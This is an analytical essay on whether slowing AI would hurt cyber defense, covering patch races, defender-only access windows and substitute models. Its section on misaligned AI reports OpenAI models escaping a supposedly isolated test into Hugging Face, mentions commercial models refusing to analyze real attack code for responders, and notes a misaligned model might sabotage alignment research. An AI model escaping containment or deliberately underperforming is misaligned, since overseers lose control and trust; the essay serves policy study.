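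Many of them have escaped serious attacks so far because skilled attackers are scarce and have better targets. Murphy and Stone expect AI to end this protection by letting attackers run many break-ins at once without supervising each one, letting people with little training join in, and making it harder for investigators to trace an attack to a person or group. A small firm that was not worth a week of a skilled criminal's time may be worth attacking if the attempt takes only a few dollars of computing. The UK institute estimated that one long attempt on a simulated network cost $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices.

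Murphy and Stone also describe a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides favors attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. To see why, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender are equally likely to find each one. The attacker can use any flaw that he finds and the defender misses.

- If each side finds 10% of the flaws, about 9 are open to attack.
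- If each side finds 50%, about 25 are.
- If each side finds 90%, the number falls back to about 9.

Better AI for both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. A large vendor that already finds and fixes most of its flaws would lose from a delay. But suppose a firm keeps finding only 10% of its flaws while attackers go from finding 10% to finding 90%. The flaws that attackers find and the firm misses would rise from 9 in every 100 to 81, so the firm would gain from a delay that slowed the attackers.

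Past attacks suggest that extra time could help organizations that are slowly working through their updates. In 2017, two months after Microsoft released a patch, the WannaCry attack locked hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Organizations that were still installing their updates would have been safe if the attack had come a few months later.

Extra weeks alone probably would not have protected Equifax, a US credit reporting company. It learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and began patching within days, but staff missed one old application and thought the job was done. About ten weeks later, attackers began exploiting the flaw, and they stole records on some 148 million Americans. An audit years before had found eight weaknesses in how the company handled patches and recommended automatic tools and a proper inventory of its systems, but the company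 had not acted on the recommendations.

### Giving defenders the model first

Early access lets defenders keep a lead without slowing anyone's research. Ee and Kraprayoon use the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI's cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A developer can offer weak capabilities to everyone, give stronger ones only to vetted users, and reserve the most dangerous for a few defenders. In May 2025, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed small coalitions of AI developers and companies such as Apple and CrowdStrike to find and fix flaws in important software. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Claude Mythos Preview, closely resembled that plan.

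*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which an AI company decides how many weeks to give defenders sole access to a new AI model. A defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws. Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw, with some probability of success.

Defenders have to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Users install the patch at about 11% a week, so full protection takes another nine weeks no matter what AI anyone has. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, they can work backwards from it to discover the flaw.

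Landolt and colleagues could not observe the success rates, so they had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results. For Mythos Preview, the estimates were 31% a week for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing one. The defender's own steps are at least as likely to succeed as the attacker's, but there are more of them.

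A step with a 26% chance of being completed each week takes an average of 1/0.26, or about 3.8, weeks. The average time each side needs is the sum of the average times for its steps.

| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Both have o4-mini | 22.6 weeks | 21.0 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 weeks | 15.0 weeks |
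| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

With the two older models, the defender ships a patch before the attacker has an exploit, on average. With the three newer ones, the attacker is ready first, and his lead grows with each model. Differences of a week or so are within the uncertainty of the estimates, but the direction is consistent. In the last row, the defender has early access to the new model while the attacker still has the old one, and the patch comes out about a week and a half before the exploit.

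In the full model, giving both sides better AI made attacks more frequent but hardly changed the defender's losses, which were 13.8 units with GPT-4o and 13.2 with Mythos Preview. The best policy for Mythos Preview was a 24-week defender-only window, which cut losses by about 3.5 units, or roughly a quarter, compared with immediate public release. Some defender-only window was best in 80–95% of cases when the estimated success rates were varied at random.

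The model also includes an embargo that keeps both attackers and defenders on the previous generation of AI. If giving both sides better AI barely changes the defender's losses, then withholding it from both adds little to those losses. This is the strongest formal support for the claim that delaying AI progress does little harm, but only for a delay that covers attackers too. Even then, defenders lose the head start they would have had with the new AI model.

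The result assumes that the attacker cares only about doing damage, that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and that the race covers no more than three flaws over 48 weeks. The length of the best window also depends on the number of flaws (it was 12 weeks with one flaw instead of two) and on the penalty the researchers chose for each week of delay. For this purpose, the most doubtful assumption is that an attacker can get the new capability only from the company that built it. The 24-week window is about five and a half months, roughly as long as the open-weight lag. If an equally good open-weight model appeared after four months, the last six weeks of the window would give defenders little or no lead.

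Early access also depends on governments. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

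### When attackers have another source

Commey's model deals with the assumption that Landolt and colleagues left out. In it, a laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defense. If the laboratory restricts access, attackers and defenders each look for a substitute by stealing the model, distilling it, buying access through a middleman or waiting for a competitor's release. Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding one per unit of time.

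In Commey's main example, well-resourced attackers take about 13 months on average to find a substitute, and ordinary defenders take about 17 months. After one year of restriction, 61% of these attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders. Releasing the model immediately would therefore give access to a larger additional share of defenders (50%) than of these attackers (39%). In his terms, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

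This does not mean that release is better. Commey also counts opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and would rarely find a substitute. For them, release provides nearly the whole capability, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

He compares four policies: restricted access, a defender-only window followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. With his starting numbers, the defender-only window came out slightly ahead of open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards ranked first in 44%, the defender-only window in 31%, restricted access in 18%, and open weights with almost no safeguards in 7%.

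These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and he says they aren't probabilities. Restricted access won 32% of the time when he widened the ranges and 8% when he narrowed them. The effect of opportunistic misuse on the results is more informative. Restricted access won 38% of cases when such misuse was in the highest quarter of its range and under 3% when it was in the lowest.

His formula for the defender-only window also shows how much slowing attackers can achieve. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the chance that protection is in place before attackers have the capability is

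μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The table applies it to a one-year window.

| Average time for defenders to deploy | Average time for attackers to find a substitute | Chance that defenders are first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 13 months | 70% |
| 2 years | 13 months | 26% |
| 2 years | 25 months | 32% |
| 1 year | 13 months | 44% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 11% |

For a defender who needs two years, halving the attackers' speed raises the chance of being first from 26% to 32%, while doubling the defender's speed raises it to 44%. Speeding up the defender helps more because the window closes after a year, and slower attackers don't help a defender who hasn't finished by then. Money spent on faster installation may therefore help an overloaded hospital more than slowing attackers by the same proportion. A slowdown that also delayed the public release would lengthen the window and narrow the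 difference.

Both papers concern the release of a finished model, so they only approximate pacing, which delays the building of new models and gives nobody an early copy. Commey's reasoning still applies to a slowdown among a few leading developers. If a hostile state already has an equally capable model, restricting one laboratory's version leaves that state's ability unchanged and may take tools away from defenders.

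### China's zero-COVID exit

Ee and Kraprayoon support buffers but warn that people may waste them. They give the example of China, which stopped COVID-19 from spreading inside its borders after its first lockdowns and kept the virus out for about two years under its "zero COVID" policy. But its vaccines were less effective than the mRNA ones, and few vulnerable elderly people took them. When the policy ended, a large wave of deaths followed.

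People foresaw the problem while the policy was still in force. An article from the Center for Global Development, a research organization, said that China obviously needed more effective vaccines but seemed unlikely to adopt them because it was reluctant to take foreign ones. The article added that even if China changed course, immunity would take at least a few months to improve.

The two years were worth something, since many people who might have died in 2020 survived them. But other countries already had a better vaccine, so China did not need more time to invent one. It still had to approve that vaccine and campaign to persuade the elderly to take it, and neither happens merely because time passes. A buffer helps with work that is already under way and needs more time, such as testing a patch or training staff.

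Murphy and Stone's account of business gives reason to expect the same mistake in cybersecurity. Firms tend to raise security spending sharply after an attack, and managers have no reason to increase the budget after a year without one. A slowdown that kept attackers weak for another year might therefore lead to another year of low spending. The delay would still prevent the attacks that would have happened in that year, but firms would be little better prepared at the end of it.

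Ee and Kraprayoon want a program modeled on Operation Warp Speed to make use of the time. Governments would decide which defenders to help first, starting with services such as power, water and transport. They would pay to turn general AI models into tools those organizations can use, then send engineers to install the tools. A US health research agency is already spending more than $40 million on automatic patching tools for hospitals, and one of the teams is building a digital copy of a hospital to test them on.

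They also admit that buffers have drawbacks. Holding back a model delays its benefits, including lifesaving ones. It also makes a company's claims about what the model can do harder for outsiders to check, and divides organizations into those with access and those without.

### Defenses against misaligned AI

Toner says her argument does not cover the risk that AI systems escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals using dangerous tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than humans. The comparison between attackers and defenders also changes, because the AI that would do the damage may be the same model that would help prevent it.

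Slow adoption is a weak reason to think that delaying AI progress would do little harm here, because AI companies apply many of the defenses to their own systems. They monitor what a model does, isolate it during tests and train it to behave as intended. A company that invents a better monitor can start using it within days if it chooses to.

Some of the most useful defensive measures may not depend on better AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from a test environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from poor containment like this, and that any organization can practice containment without owning an advanced model. A slowdown wouldn't delay that work and would give companies more time to do it before their models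 got better at escaping.

The victims of such an incident may need AI immediately, though. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to study more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused to handle real attack code, so they ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how much the model helped. But if open-weight models had been much weaker at the time, the investigation would probably have taken longer.

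Alignment research is harder to classify. Amodei wants a slowdown partly to give companies more time for it. The objection is that AI may soon do much of the research itself, in which case slowing AI would slow the research too. Whether a slowdown would then be harmful depends on what else it delays.

Suppose researchers using today's models make one unit of progress a year. The next generation of models, due in one year, would double that rate, and a dangerous model is due in two years.

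| What is delayed by a year | Progress before the dangerous model arrives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 units |
| Both the next generation and the dangerous model | 4 units |
| Only the dangerous model | 5 units |
| Only the next generation | 2 units |

If slowing AI development delays both the better research tools and the dangerous model by a year, researchers gain a year of work, but at the slower rate possible without those tools. They would gain more from a pause that came after the tools arrived but before the dangerous model was built. They lose if a cautious company delays its next generation of models while a competitor builds the dangerous model on schedule.

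Doubling the rate may also be optimistic. By Amdahl's law, if half of alignment research is human judgment that AI can't speed up, even an infinitely fast AI would only double the rate of progress. The smaller the share that AI can do, the more the research depends on calendar time, and the less it loses from a slowdown in AI. A misaligned model could also do the research badly on purpose, so people would have to spend time checking its work.

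The wording of a pacing rule could determine which row of the table applies. Unless lawmakers made an exception, Amodei's waiting period on using a new model to improve later ones could delay alignment research as well as capabilities work, since both aim to improve later models. An exception would be hard to enforce, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful.
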